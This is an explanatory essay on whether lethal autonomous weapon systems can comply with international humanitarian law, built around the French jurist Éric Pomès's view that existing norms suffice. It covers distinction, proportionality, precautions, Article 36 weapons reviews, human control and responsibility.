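# Éric Pomès on whether lethal autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law

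## Who is Éric Pomès, and what legal question do autonomous weapons raise?

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Diplomats usually call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system" (SALA in French), and its opponents call it a "killer robot". International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a conflict may fight. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An attacker may target only combatants and military objectives, must not attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and must take precautions against mistakes. The drafters could mostly assume that a person would select each target. Since 2014, governments have debated in Geneva how these duties apply when software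 selects the targets.

Éric Pomès is a French legal scholar at the Institut Catholique d'Études Supérieures (ICES) in La Roche-sur-Yon, and took up the subject before those talks began. In December 2010 the French army's officer schools held a day of presentations in Paris on the legal side of military ground robots. The programme, Écoles de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan's *Robots militaires terrestres* (2010), lists Pomès among four speakers in the early afternoon. It describes him as a lecturer at both ICES and Saint-Cyr and an associate researcher at two defence research centres, including Saint-Cyr's own. One of the four presentations dealt with the implications of robots for IHL and another compared drones with ground robots in international law, but the layout does not show who gave which.

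Pomès's publications include a textbook, *Droit international public* (2012), two 2015 texts on military robots, and a 2017 article on new technology and IHL. The papers from the 2010 meeting became a book, Doaré and Hude's *Les Robots au coeur du champ de bataille* (2011). Its library record lists no chapters, so it does not show whether Pomès wrote one.

*Robotisation et sécurité internationale* (Pomès, 2015), the better-known of the 2015 texts, asks whether military robots cause international insecurity or result from it. According to the abstract, robots can contribute to insecurity but can also, under certain conditions, help to remedy it. This does not settle whether such robots can comply with IHL, because a weapon could reduce tension at a border and still break the rules on attacks.

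Pomès's legal view appears in the other two texts. One is a chapter in *Drones et killer robots* (2015), edited by Ronan Doaré, Didier Danet and Gérard de Boisboissel and subtitled "should we ban them?" Danet's presentation of the book, published by Theatrum Belli as *A LIRE : Drones et « killer robots »*, places Pomès among those who oppose a ban because they think existing norms are enough to prevent and punish the abuses people might commit with autonomous robots. In *Technological Innovations and International Humanitarian Law*, Pomès (2017) argues more broadly that robots and cyberwar create new challenges for IHL, but that the law is flexible enough to adapt. He calls statements that it is obsolete "primarily political in nature".

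An abstract and a colleague's one-sentence summary are thin evidence for a whole legal position. The keywords of the 2017 article include distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, and the bibliography of *Technological Innovations and International Humanitarian Law* includes specialist work on how well autonomous weapons comply with those rules. But the abstract and summary give Pomès's conclusions without his reasoning, and neither applies a particular rule to a particular weapon, so that reasoning has to come from other writers.

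### What makes a weapon autonomous

The crew of a remotely piloted drone may sit thousands of kilometres away, but they watch the video, choose the target and release the missile. Danet therefore wants to keep drones out of the argument about killer robots. Writing in Theatrum Belli about American targeted killings in Afghanistan and Yemen, Danet argues that the problem is the policy much more than the pairing of a drone with a Hellfire missile. The same legal objections would have applied if the United States had carried out the policy with crewed aircraft.

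The line between an autonomous weapon and an automatic one is harder to draw. In *Terminator Ethics*, Jeangène Vilmer (2014) bases the distinction on the setting. An automatic system runs a preset routine in a controlled environment, while an autonomous one determines whether and when to act in a changing environment. A ship's gun that fires at anything approaching at missile speed is closer to automatic, and a munition that circles a wide area searching for a target is closer to autonomous. Jeangène Vilmer adds that no weapon system entirely escapes human intervention, which helps correct the impression given by the phrase "killer robot".

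Ancelin (2016), *Les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes (SALA)*, quotes a plainer test that a United Nations rapporteur proposed in 2013: once activated, the weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL, focuses on the user, who activates the weapon without choosing or knowing the specific target, or knowing exactly when and where the strike will occur.

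The ICRC's description is probably the most useful of these for a lawyer, because the duties in an attack fall on people and the description identifies what those people do not know. It also makes the line between autonomous and automatic weapons look unclear, since someone who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, or when. States have not agreed on a definition either. The United Nations' *Systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (2024), the Secretary-General's summary of government submissions, lists their various definitions without adopting one.

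The choice of definition has consequences. Danet starts from the philosophical sense of autonomy, the capacity to give oneself one's own law, and doubts that a ban could achieve much when its central term is so hard to define. *In times of remote-control war*, Ryfman's review of the 2015 volume, reports that Danet goes further and holds that the killer robot does not exist. Ryfman calls the argument rigorous but rather peremptory, since it assumes that existing systems will never evolve.

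A simpler objection is that such weapons, on the rapporteur's definition, already existed in 2015. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, flies over an area, detects a transmitting radar and dives into it without an operator choosing the individual radar. The Harpy does not give itself its own law, but it still raises the legal question because the person who launches it does not know which object it will strike.

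Weapons of this general kind have since become common. An ICRC (2025) article on changes in warfare describes uncrewed and autonomous systems as the most visible and most widely adopted military innovation of the past ten years. The American Replicator programme, which began in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems. But "autonomous" often refers to flying or navigating, while the sense that matters here is selecting targets. A drone that only finds its own way home is therefore not an autonomous weapon. In Ukraine, some attack drones fly the last stretch by themselves after an operator has marked the target, so that jamming cannot stop them. A person has still selected the target. If a drone loses contact and then finds a target of its own, no person has selected it, even though the two drones may look identical from the outside.

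The debate over a ban also continues. In June 2026 the European affairs committee of France's National Assembly reported on a proposed resolution in favour of a binding treaty that would contain both prohibitions and regulations (Pribetich, 2026, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*). Pomès's 2015 position that existing norms suffice is therefore relevant to a choice French legislators still face.

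### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

An attack can violate international humanitarian law because the weapon itself is unlawful or because someone uses a lawful weapon unlawfully, and much of the debate about autonomous weapons confuses the two. Some weapons are unlawful whoever uses them and wherever. Additional Protocol I forbids weapons whose nature is to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, as well as attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. States have also banned particular weapons by treaty, including chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Any other weapon is lawful in itself, and the legal question is how someone uses it. For example, a soldier who fires a rifle at a civilian commits an unlawful attack, but the rifle is still a lawful weapon.

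Danet applies this directly to robots, arguing that a military robot should not be condemned *per se*. This is largely right, because autonomy concerns how a target is selected and need not affect the kind of wound the weapon inflicts. An autonomous launcher can fire the same missile as a crewed one. The rule on unnecessary suffering will therefore seldom decide whether an autonomous weapon is lawful, which depends instead on whether people can direct it at a military objective.

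That depends heavily on where they send it. If a commander launches a radar-hunting munition over open sea, where the only radars within reach belong to enemy warships, the commander cannot say which ship it will hit, but whatever it hits will be a military objective. If the same munition circles near a city whose airport uses radar to guide civilian flights, and it cannot tell the two kinds of radar apart, launching it there looks unlawful. To show that autonomous weapons are unlawful by nature, as a class, one would have to show that none of them could be directed at a military objective in any setting, and the open-sea case makes that very difficult.

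The distinction between a fault in the weapon and misuse of it is less clear for autonomous weapons than for rifles, though. A person firing a rifle does all of the aiming, but an autonomous weapon's software does part of it, based on decisions engineers made months or years before the launch. If a system regularly mistakes ambulances for military trucks, the weapon itself is faulty wherever it is used. A commander who knows about the fault and launches it near a hospital anyway has also misused it, so the same strike can be criticized on both grounds. Danet's Hellfire comparison concerned drones, whose targets are chosen entirely by people, so it applies less well when the machine makes part of that choice.

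It also helps to separate the claim that these weapons are unlawful from the claim that states should ban them. Jean-Marie Fardeau, then the French director of Human Rights Watch, argued for a preventive ban in the 2015 volume, and Ryfman lists four reasons:

- the weapons cannot respect IHL;
- they lack human emotions;
- they make it easier to go to war;
- they make it unclear who is responsible for the damage, especially harm to civilians.

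Only one of Human Rights Watch's objections, the one about respect for IHL, is that the weapons cannot comply with the law. A machine without compassion might still hit only military objectives, and a weapon that makes war more tempting might do so because it is accurate. States may ban a weapon for reasons like these without first finding that it breaks existing law. The worry about responsibility is closer to the legal question, since rules restrain little if nobody is held responsible for breaking them, but failing to punish an unlawful attack is different from the attack itself. A reply to Human Rights Watch about compliance would therefore leave much of its case unanswered.

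The opposite camp also takes a shortcut by answering that there is no "legal vacuum". Caroline Brandao, a lawyer associated with the Red Cross movement, says this in the same volume, and Ryfman finds the passage understandable but too optimistic. Danet agrees with Brandao and points out that the French Civil Code's articles on liability are older than the car, yet judges applied them to traffic accidents without difficulty.

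The analogy is a good argument that old law covers new machines, but it does not show that the old law is good enough. In 1985 the French parliament passed a special statute on compensation for traffic accident victims because the general rules had served them badly. A law can also apply to a machine that is unable to comply with it, as a speed limit applies to a car with no brakes, so the analogy does not show whether a given machine can do what the law demands.

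The question of whether autonomous weapons can comply with IHL has two parts. The first is whether compliance is possible in principle, meaning that some weapon, in at least some circumstances, could carry out an attack that satisfies the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. If a single lawful use is enough, the open-sea case very nearly settles this part. The second and more useful part is how far the lawful cases extend, because the answer gets much harder when the targets are people and the setting is a town.

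The other question is what people must do to keep their use of a weapon within those cases. They have to examine it before it enters service and decide where it may operate, for how long and against what. In a paper that calls for new treaty rules, the ICRC (2026) argues for limits on the area, duration and scale of use so that operators keep their judgment and control over the use of force. In response to the promise that new weapons will be more humane, it says it has seen massive and indiscriminate destruction, and no better results for civilians, in the most technologically sophisticated of today's conflicts. That observation covers high-technology warfare in general, so it does not prove that autonomy caused the harm. But it suggests that we can infer rather little about how armed forces will use a weapon from the fact that it can be used lawfully.

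According to Danet, Pomès claims in the 2015 chapter that existing norms can prevent and punish abuses. That claim mainly concerns this second question, because it is about the people who build, buy and launch the weapons. It leaves open how well any machine can tell a soldier from a civilian.

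## Can an autonomous weapon respect distinction, proportionality and precautions?

Telling a soldier from a civilian is hard partly because a person's legal status depends on what they are doing and why. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

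### Recognising a radar and recognising a surrender

An enemy submarine passes the first test by its nature. A weapon can look for its sonar signature, shape and direction of travel, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* contrasts this with a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, because fleeing civilians may drive trucks of the same shape. A truck is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, and a hotel only while it houses troops. If there is doubt about an object normally used for civilian purposes, Article 52 requires that it be presumed civilian.

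The ICRC therefore wants states to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships. Even these can stop being lawful targets, since a warship may surrender and destroying an abandoned radar may bring no military advantage. But a commander can often rule out such changes for the next hour, whereas a truck's use can change whenever someone gets in.

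People are even harder to classify. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 41 protects fighters who surrender or who are defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A camera could record the same movements whatever the thief's motive, but the law forbids attacking a thief who acts for personal gain and allows soldiers to attack one who wants to help their enemy, for as long as the participation lasts.

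Surrender is also hard to recognise, because there is no single agreed sign for it. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to aim it. Failing to recognise surrender could also violate Article 40, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks a swarm of anti-personnel weapons with this flaw could leave no survivors.

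Human soldiers, too, must infer intentions from behaviour and surroundings. They are sometimes wrong, and the law allows for honest and reasonable mistakes. The ICRC argues that no formula can capture all the signs that a person is legally protected. This is a strong argument against weapons that compare sensor readings with a stored profile, but a weaker one against software that interprets a whole scene. Image recognition has also improved a great deal since this debate began. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes critics who expect "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, which leaves open whether the obstacle will last.

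The same article also describes the worry that autonomous weapons may be unpredictable. It is hard to solve both problems at once. A simple weapon that reacts to one radar frequency is predictable but cannot take context into account. A weapon trained on examples may handle context better, but its user may be unable to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar place. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and compares using one to firing blind. In August 2026 the ICRC added that artificial intelligence makes these weapons far less predictable, especially when it is non-deterministic, meaning it can respond differently to the same input.

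Requiring an explanation as well as a prediction may be asking too much. Gunners cannot say where a particular shell will land, but they know from testing how widely shells scatter, and they use that to decide whether to fire near a village. The comparison is imperfect because shells scatter around a point the gunner chose, while an autonomous weapon can go wrong wherever something resembles its target. Its accuracy on a test range is not much use to a commander who does not know what else is in the area.

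### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an anti-radar weapon attacks 95% of the enemy radars it encounters and mistakenly attacks 2% of the civilian emitters, such as airport and weather radars. The table shows the expected results in three places.

| Place | Enemy radars | Civilian emitters | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Wrong attacks as a share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
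| Open sea | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Front line | 10 | 100 | 9.5 | 2 | about 17% |
| Near a city | 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 4 | about 81% |

The weapon and its two percentages are the same in all three places. Near the city, civilian emitters outnumber enemy radars by 200 to 1, so even a low error rate produces more wrong attacks than correct ones. If the crew of the single enemy radar switched it off, as crews sometimes do to escape such weapons, every attack would be wrong.

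The treaty sets no acceptable percentage of wrong attacks. According to the ICRC, a user who activates a weapon when civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it commits an indiscriminate attack. By that reasoning, the front-line launch would be indiscriminate as well as the one near the city, because the user expects two wrong attacks. A more permissive reading would treat these errors like stray shells, as incidental harm that the commander must weigh under the proportionality rule. The weapon could then be used in areas with both civilian and military vehicles if the targets were valuable enough.

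The stricter reading seems right for the launch near the city, where the weapon would hit about four civilian emitters for every enemy radar. It would be too strict for a weapon that made one mistake in a thousand attacks, since no weapon is free of error. Cases between these two, such as the front-line launch, are hard to judge.

The 2% figure is also reliable only if the area resembles the test range. An enemy who learned which signals attract the weapon could imitate them near civilian sites. Neither percentage measures harm, since a wrong attack on an unattended weather radar may hurt nobody and a correct attack on a military radar beside a block of flats may kill dozens.

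### Weighing harm before launch

Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. (Proportionality has another meaning in the law on resorting to war. There, as *Éthique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022) explains, it limits how a state that has come under attack may defend itself.)

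Software can help with the civilian harm side of the comparison by counting the people near a target and estimating the blast. It would struggle more with indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power, which the ICRC also includes when they are reasonably foreseeable. Military advantage has no natural unit, and it can change while the target and the civilians around it stay the same. Destroying a radar may open a route for a whole air campaign, or achieve almost nothing a week later because the aircraft now fly another way. Even with perfect information, somebody has to decide whether five deaths are excessive for that gain, and the treaty gives no formula for weighing them.

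A commander can make such a decision in advance. Officers plan many air strikes days ahead, against buildings whose surroundings they have studied. But a commander using an autonomous weapon does not know which radar it will find or who will be nearby. One solution is to assess the worst case. If the least valuable radar in the area would justify the greatest civilian harm that any strike there could cause, then every possible strike passes the test.

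The ICRC requires something close to this. Before activating the weapon, its user must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time the weapon is active, while allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. That is manageable at sea or in an empty desert. In a city, the worst case would nearly always involve excessive civilian harm, so the method would rule out the weapon even if most of its strikes would have been lawful.

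A commander might instead give the weapon a limit, such as never striking if it detects more than two people near the target. The weapon would then only have to count people, because the commander would already have judged proportionality. This division seems sensible, but the limit depends on the target's military value when the commander set it, and that value can fall while the weapon is still searching.

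States also disagree about what counts as a single attack. Some assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole rather than part by part. If a weapon struck ten radars in an afternoon, a government taking this view could use the gains from nine strikes to excuse a tenth that was hard to justify alone. The ICRC treats each selection of a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It argues partly that people must make the legal assessments, and that activation is their last chance to do so. Someone who thinks a machine may make those assessments would reject that argument. But the ICRC also points to the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mines, and that comparison holds even if machines may make legal assessments.

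### Who can call off an attack?

Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* examines three parts of Article 57: a general duty of constant care to spare civilians, specific precautions in attack, and a rule on choosing between targets. One of the specific precautions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances.

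An attacker using a guided missile verifies a particular object. The user of an autonomous weapon can verify only that whatever matches its target profile, within a certain area and time, will be military. That requires recent intelligence about the area. A week-old survey of emitters would not be enough where mobile radars come and go. The user also needs some understanding of how the sensors perform at night, in bad weather or against deception. The ICRC compares this understanding to what users of guided bombs need to know about false GPS signals and smoke that blocks a laser.

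Attackers must also choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. A commander who has both an autonomous munition and artillery may therefore be obliged to use the munition if it would hit a radar more precisely than a barrage. But if a remotely piloted drone would do the job equally well with a person watching, the same duty is a reason to use the drone instead. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. A weapon that strikes the first match it finds doesn't compare targets, so the commander has to do so beforehand and draw the search area around the safer one.

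The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the hardest to fulfil. It applies if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm will be excessive. Article 57 assigns the duty of verification to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but does not specify who must cancel. A lawyer could therefore argue that software may do so, and that a munition complies if it breaks off its attack when it detects a school bus. But if the operator cannot see the bus and the software does not recognise it, the danger is apparent to neither and the attack continues.

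Almost all the autonomous weapons now in use have an operator who can intervene in real time, as with the guns that defend ships against missiles. An operator may be unable to intervene when a munition searches alone over a distant area, especially if the enemy jams its radio link. Jeangène Vilmer lists reduced dependence on communications among the advantages of autonomous weapons, yet an operator needs those communications to call off an attack. Without them, either the software must abort the attack itself or the user must rely on limits set in advance. One such limit is a timer that ends the search, but it would not react to a ceasefire that begins after launch.

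A defender of these weapons can reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and the law does not forbid artillery. This is a good reply for a weapon that searches alone only for the last minute of its flight, since a shell also spends perhaps a minute in the air and the situation has little time to change. It is a much weaker reply for munitions that can search for hours.

### Would better machines remove the objections?

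Most of these difficulties depend on what machines can perceive and how well people can foresee their behaviour, so better technology could reduce them. According to Les carnets du CAPS, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, won three years of funding from the US Army Research Office in 2006 to develop a kind of artificial conscience, and is among those who think future robots could respect the law of war better than people do. Part of his argument is that soldiers sometimes kill out of fear or anger, while a robot can hold its fire because it does not need to protect its own life.

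If Arkin is right, autonomous weapons could save lives, but outperforming soldiers would not by itself make them lawful. A weapon that makes half as many mistakes as a frightened conscript may still be unlawful to launch over a crowded street if its user cannot foresee what it will hit. Still, it would be odd to require perfection of machines when no army has achieved it.

Jeangène Vilmer, who would regulate these weapons rather than ban them, pointed out in 2014 that neither side could prove its prediction about how well they would comply. The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux* is more cautious and supports France's decision to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, partly because they would offer no assurance of respecting IHL. That is a good reason for caution now, but successful testing would weaken it.

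Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues for a ban on grounds that testing could not refute. In an article for the Revue internationale de la Croix-Rouge's *Guerre et nouvelles technologies* (2012), he bases the ban on human rights and humanitarian principles, and holds that the decision to kill requires human judgment. On this view, a machine that always picked lawful targets would still not exercise judgment, just as a program that predicted every verdict correctly would not give anyone a trial. Human Rights Watch (2016) combines objections of this kind with its doubts about compliance. Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur behind the 2013 definition, treated the two as separate questions in his *Rapport du Rapporteur spécial sur les exécutions extrajudiciaires, sommaires ou arbitraires*.

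Article 57 only partly supports Asaro's position. Its drafters surely had people in mind when they wrote of those who plan or decide on an attack. But a commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target, and then launches a radar-seeking munition, has planned and decided on an attack. The ICRC also insists on human judgment, but accepts that people can exercise it before activation if they restrict the weapon tightly enough. Asaro is stricter and would require a person to judge each killing. That requirement may be morally right, but it is hard to derive from the treaty and would seem to rule out naval mines as well.

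Pomès argues in *Technological Innovations and International Humanitarian Law* that the law is flexible enough to adapt, which is partly persuasive. Much of that flexibility comes from words like "feasible" and "excessive", which can apply to any technology because they leave so much to the judgment of the person applying them. This supports the conclusion that the law is not obsolete, but it also explains why engineers cannot simply write the rules into software. The law's flexibility is therefore a better argument for weapons whose users make the legal judgments than for machines that would have to make them.

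Opponents who want a legal rule that even a perfect machine would break often turn to the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. The clause, restated in Additional Protocol I, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch describes it as the only provision of IHL that sets a baseline of protection where no specific text applies, and wants states to examine fully autonomous weapons under it. Stop Killer Robots (2018) argues that letting a machine choose whether a person lives or dies is contrary to the principle of humanity, because a machine has no moral judgment or compassion.

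Better sensors would not answer that argument, but its legal basis is less certain than that of the three rules. The clause concerns cases that treaties do not cover, and the rules on attacks already apply to autonomous weapons. Opponents of these weapons can reply that none of those rules deals specifically with letting a machine choose whom to kill, but they would still have to show what public conscience demands. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not find that nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance. Judges that cautious would probably want more than campaign reports and opinion polls before reading a ban on autonomous weapons into the clause.

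## What legal review and human control would compliance require?

Even if the Martens clause does not ban autonomous weapons, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the Protocol or any other international rule that binds it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts this among the few rules of IHL that apply in peacetime. As the editorial in the Revue internationale de la Croix-Rouge points out, the duty covers study and development as well as purchase and adoption, so lawyers should be involved while engineers can still change the design. The United States never ratified the Protocol but has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

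The state must determine whether use of the weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so identifying one lawful use, such as a radar-hunting munition over open sea, does not complete the review. The reviewers need not consider every possible misuse, because the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol limits the inquiry to the weapon's normal, expected use. If they find problems within that range, they can usually restrict the weapon instead of rejecting it.

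The Protocol leaves the procedure to each government. Most governments that review weapons do so inside the defence ministry, where military lawyers work with engineers, doctors and weapons specialists. No rule requires an outside member, so the government that wants the weapon also judges it. Heyns, whose 2013 report the ICRC excerpts in its online casebook, describes the review as an internal process that depends on good faith, and accepts that nobody can oblige states to disclose the outcome. The main reason is military secrecy. An honest review of an autonomous weapon would list the conditions in which it fails, and an enemy could use that list. This justifies withholding test data, but it is a poor reason for hiding the procedure, which some governments publish. Even then, outsiders cannot tell whether a review was careful or a formality.

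### Reviewing a tank-hunting munition

Suppose a ministry wants to buy a munition that flies over an area for up to thirty minutes and dives on the first tank it finds. The reviewers start with the intended use. They need to know which tanks it should attack, in what terrain, who will launch it, what that person will know about the area, and whether a radio link will let anyone stop it. Describing the use as "anti-tank" would be too vague, because a tank in a desert and a tank parked beside a school raise different problems. The ministry can't rely on the seller's review, because a state that acquires a weapon has its own duty to review it, which is difficult for a small state that cannot inspect the software.

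The next step is to check the treaties that ban particular weapons. A drone that landed and waited for a soldier to walk past might count as an anti-personnel mine under the 1997 Ottawa Convention. That would rule it out for France, which is a party, but not for Finland, which has left the convention. Under the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, however, a weapon's ability to find its own target can help make it lawful. The convention exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The Franco-Swedish BONUS shell, which releases two submunitions that look for armoured vehicles as they fall, fits the exemption.

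The reviewers then apply the general rules on weapons, which forbid unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effects, and widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Because the munition's software does part of the aiming, they also have to ask whether a commander, with the information they would realistically have, could use it in line with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. For a rifle, the reviewers could largely leave those rules to whoever fires it.

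That depends on a large amount of test evidence. If the munition's true rate of wrong attacks is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no wrong attack in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So after 300 tests without a wrong attack, the true rate could still be about one in a hundred encounters, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the ministry would need about 3,000 tests without a wrong attack in each setting that might change the result, such as snow, smoke or villages. Nobody will fly that many live munitions for each setting. Simulation can supply enough tests, but it will leave out any tractors or buses that its designers didn't think to include.

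The Revue's editorial raises the question of how much uncertainty is legally acceptable, and Article 36 gives no figure. Reviewers can partly make up for weak evidence by restricting use, for example by allowing the munition only in open country that civilians have left, with a twenty-minute search and a working radio link. These restrictions should be in the manual and the training so that soldiers know them, and in the software where possible.

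Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treat the rules on legal reviews together with those on legal advice. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available to commanders when necessary. Their advice depends on the reviews because they need to know the reviewers' restrictions to tell a commander that a planned launch falls outside them.

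### When the software changes

A legal review covers one version of a weapon. If the weapon keeps learning after it enters service, it may no longer match the version that passed. A ministry can avoid this by freezing the software before deployment, so that it learns only in the laboratory and every unit behaves like the one the reviewers tested. Frozen software can still behave unexpectedly in new surroundings, but the test results at least apply to the weapon in use.

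Updates are harder to avoid, because enemies change their camouflage and jamming, and a drone whose software stays fixed for a year may stop working. Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon without defining the word. States and lawyers widely accept that a significant modification needs a new review, but they still have to decide which modifications are significant. Improving the battery display isn't significant, but retraining the software that recognises tanks surely is, even if the new version scores higher overall. It might detect more camouflaged tanks but also mistake more farm machinery for tanks. A sensible test is whether the change affects what the weapon will attack, how well its user can predict its behaviour, or whether anyone can stop it.

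By that test, a weapon can need a new review even if its code hasn't changed. If reviewers approved the munition for desert use and the army wants to use it in a river valley full of farms, the expected use has changed, and the earlier conclusion doesn't cover it.

Reviewing every update in full would take months, which is too long for an army at war. One option is to run each new version through a standard set of difficult test cases and send the lawyers only the versions whose behaviour changes. This would catch known mistakes that return but would be less effective at catching new ones, so the army would have to keep adding test cases based on reports from the field.

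### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Legal reviewers cannot know what will be present each time a weapon is used, so someone has to deal with that during use. Jeangène Vilmer (2012), in *Robots létaux autonomes*, sorts weapons by what is left for a person to do. With some, a person chooses or approves each target. With others, the machine proceeds unless a person cancels. With the most autonomous, the machine acts and no person can intervene.

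Requiring a person to approve each strike gives the most control in theory, and strictly speaking a weapon that needs this approval is not autonomous. But approval can become a formality. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. An operator who approves sixty targets an hour also has a minute for each. Whether a minute is enough depends on what the operator can see besides the machine's recommendation.

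Supervision suits defence against missiles, where a crew may have no time to approve every shot but can switch the system off if it starts firing at the wrong things. PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, wants users to be able to adjust or nullify a weapon's effects if necessary, and adds that they can do so only if they can reasonably foresee how it will react. A supervisor who does not know how the weapon normally behaves will notice a mistake only after the strike. Supervision also becomes less effective as the number of weapons grows, and one person watching fifty drones cannot really follow any of them.

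The remaining method is to set limits before launch on targets, area, duration and the number of attacks. Each limit reduces what the user has to foresee. Halving the search radius from ten kilometres to five cuts the area from about 314 square kilometres to 79, leaving a quarter as much ground to check for civilians. A cap on attacks doesn't prevent the first mistake, but it limits how many times a fault can recur before anyone notices.

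An army can combine these methods, and for most weapons it should. Limits set in advance address dangers the commander can foresee, and a supervisor can respond to some of the others. Having an operator approve each strike makes most sense where context matters most, as in a town, provided the operator has enough time and images to check the weapon's choice of target and reject it.

It is disputed whether the law requires a person to be involved at the moment of attack. Heyns cites the 1907 Hague Convention, which requires combatants to have a person in command. That provision mainly sets out which militias and volunteer corps count as lawful fighters, so it is better support for requiring a human chain of command than for requiring human approval of every shot.

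### Who answers for a wrong strike

The abstract of *Technological Innovations and International Humanitarian Law* and Danet's summary of the 2015 chapter mention neither Article 36 nor any particular form of human control, so it is unknown whether Pomès thinks Article 36 review is sufficient or would require a person to approve each strike. In the presentation of the volume by Doaré and colleagues, Danet has Pomès speak of abuses committed *par le truchement de* (by means of) autonomous robots, which hints that he holds a person responsible and sees the robot as an instrument. The phrase is Danet's, but it fits the claim that abuses can be punished under existing norms, since a weapon cannot be punished.

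Treating the weapon as an instrument partly settles who is responsible for what it does. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation. It can't avoid that responsibility by blaming the software. A commander who knowingly launches a faulty weapon among civilians may also be held responsible.

Responsibility for accidents is harder to assign, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and when a weapon fails unexpectedly there may be nobody who had either. The Revue's editorial raises the question of whether a proven malfunction can clear the operator, and whether the designer should then be liable. Everyone involved may have acted reasonably, with the commander relying on the review, the reviewers on the tests, and the engineers on a description of a battlefield that turned out to be wrong.

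Danet replies that disputes over shared responsibility are not unique to robots, and compares them with lawsuits over medical errors and industrial accidents. This is a good answer about compensation, because courts can divide damages among several parties. It is less helpful about criminal punishment, though deadly attacks without robots can also go unprosecuted. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The US military disciplined sixteen of its members but brought no criminal charges, saying that none of them had meant to hit a hospital. Autonomous weapons could make such cases more common by spreading the relevant decisions over more people and more years. Danet seems to see this danger. According to Ryfman, the conclusion of the 2015 volume raises the question of how armies can benefit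 from artificial intelligence without diluting operational and political responsibility.

Records would help investigators establish who was responsible for a violation. In the same volume, Alexandre Mayol and Julie David propose tracing how military robots are manufactured and registering each machine. A student report, the École de guerre économique's *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, goes further and recommends that France require the decisions of partly autonomous weapons to be traceable, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened after a suspected violation. A log of what the sensors detected, which software version was running and which limits the commander had set would make it much harder for a careless commander to blame the machine, though it would not make anyone responsible if no one was at fault.

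### France and the ICRC

France's Comité d'éthique de la défense, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 for reasons beyond doubts about IHL. It argued that they would break the chain of command and conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must remain free to dispose of its armed forces. The committee also considered them contrary to the honour, dignity, restraint and humanity on which French soldiers base their service.

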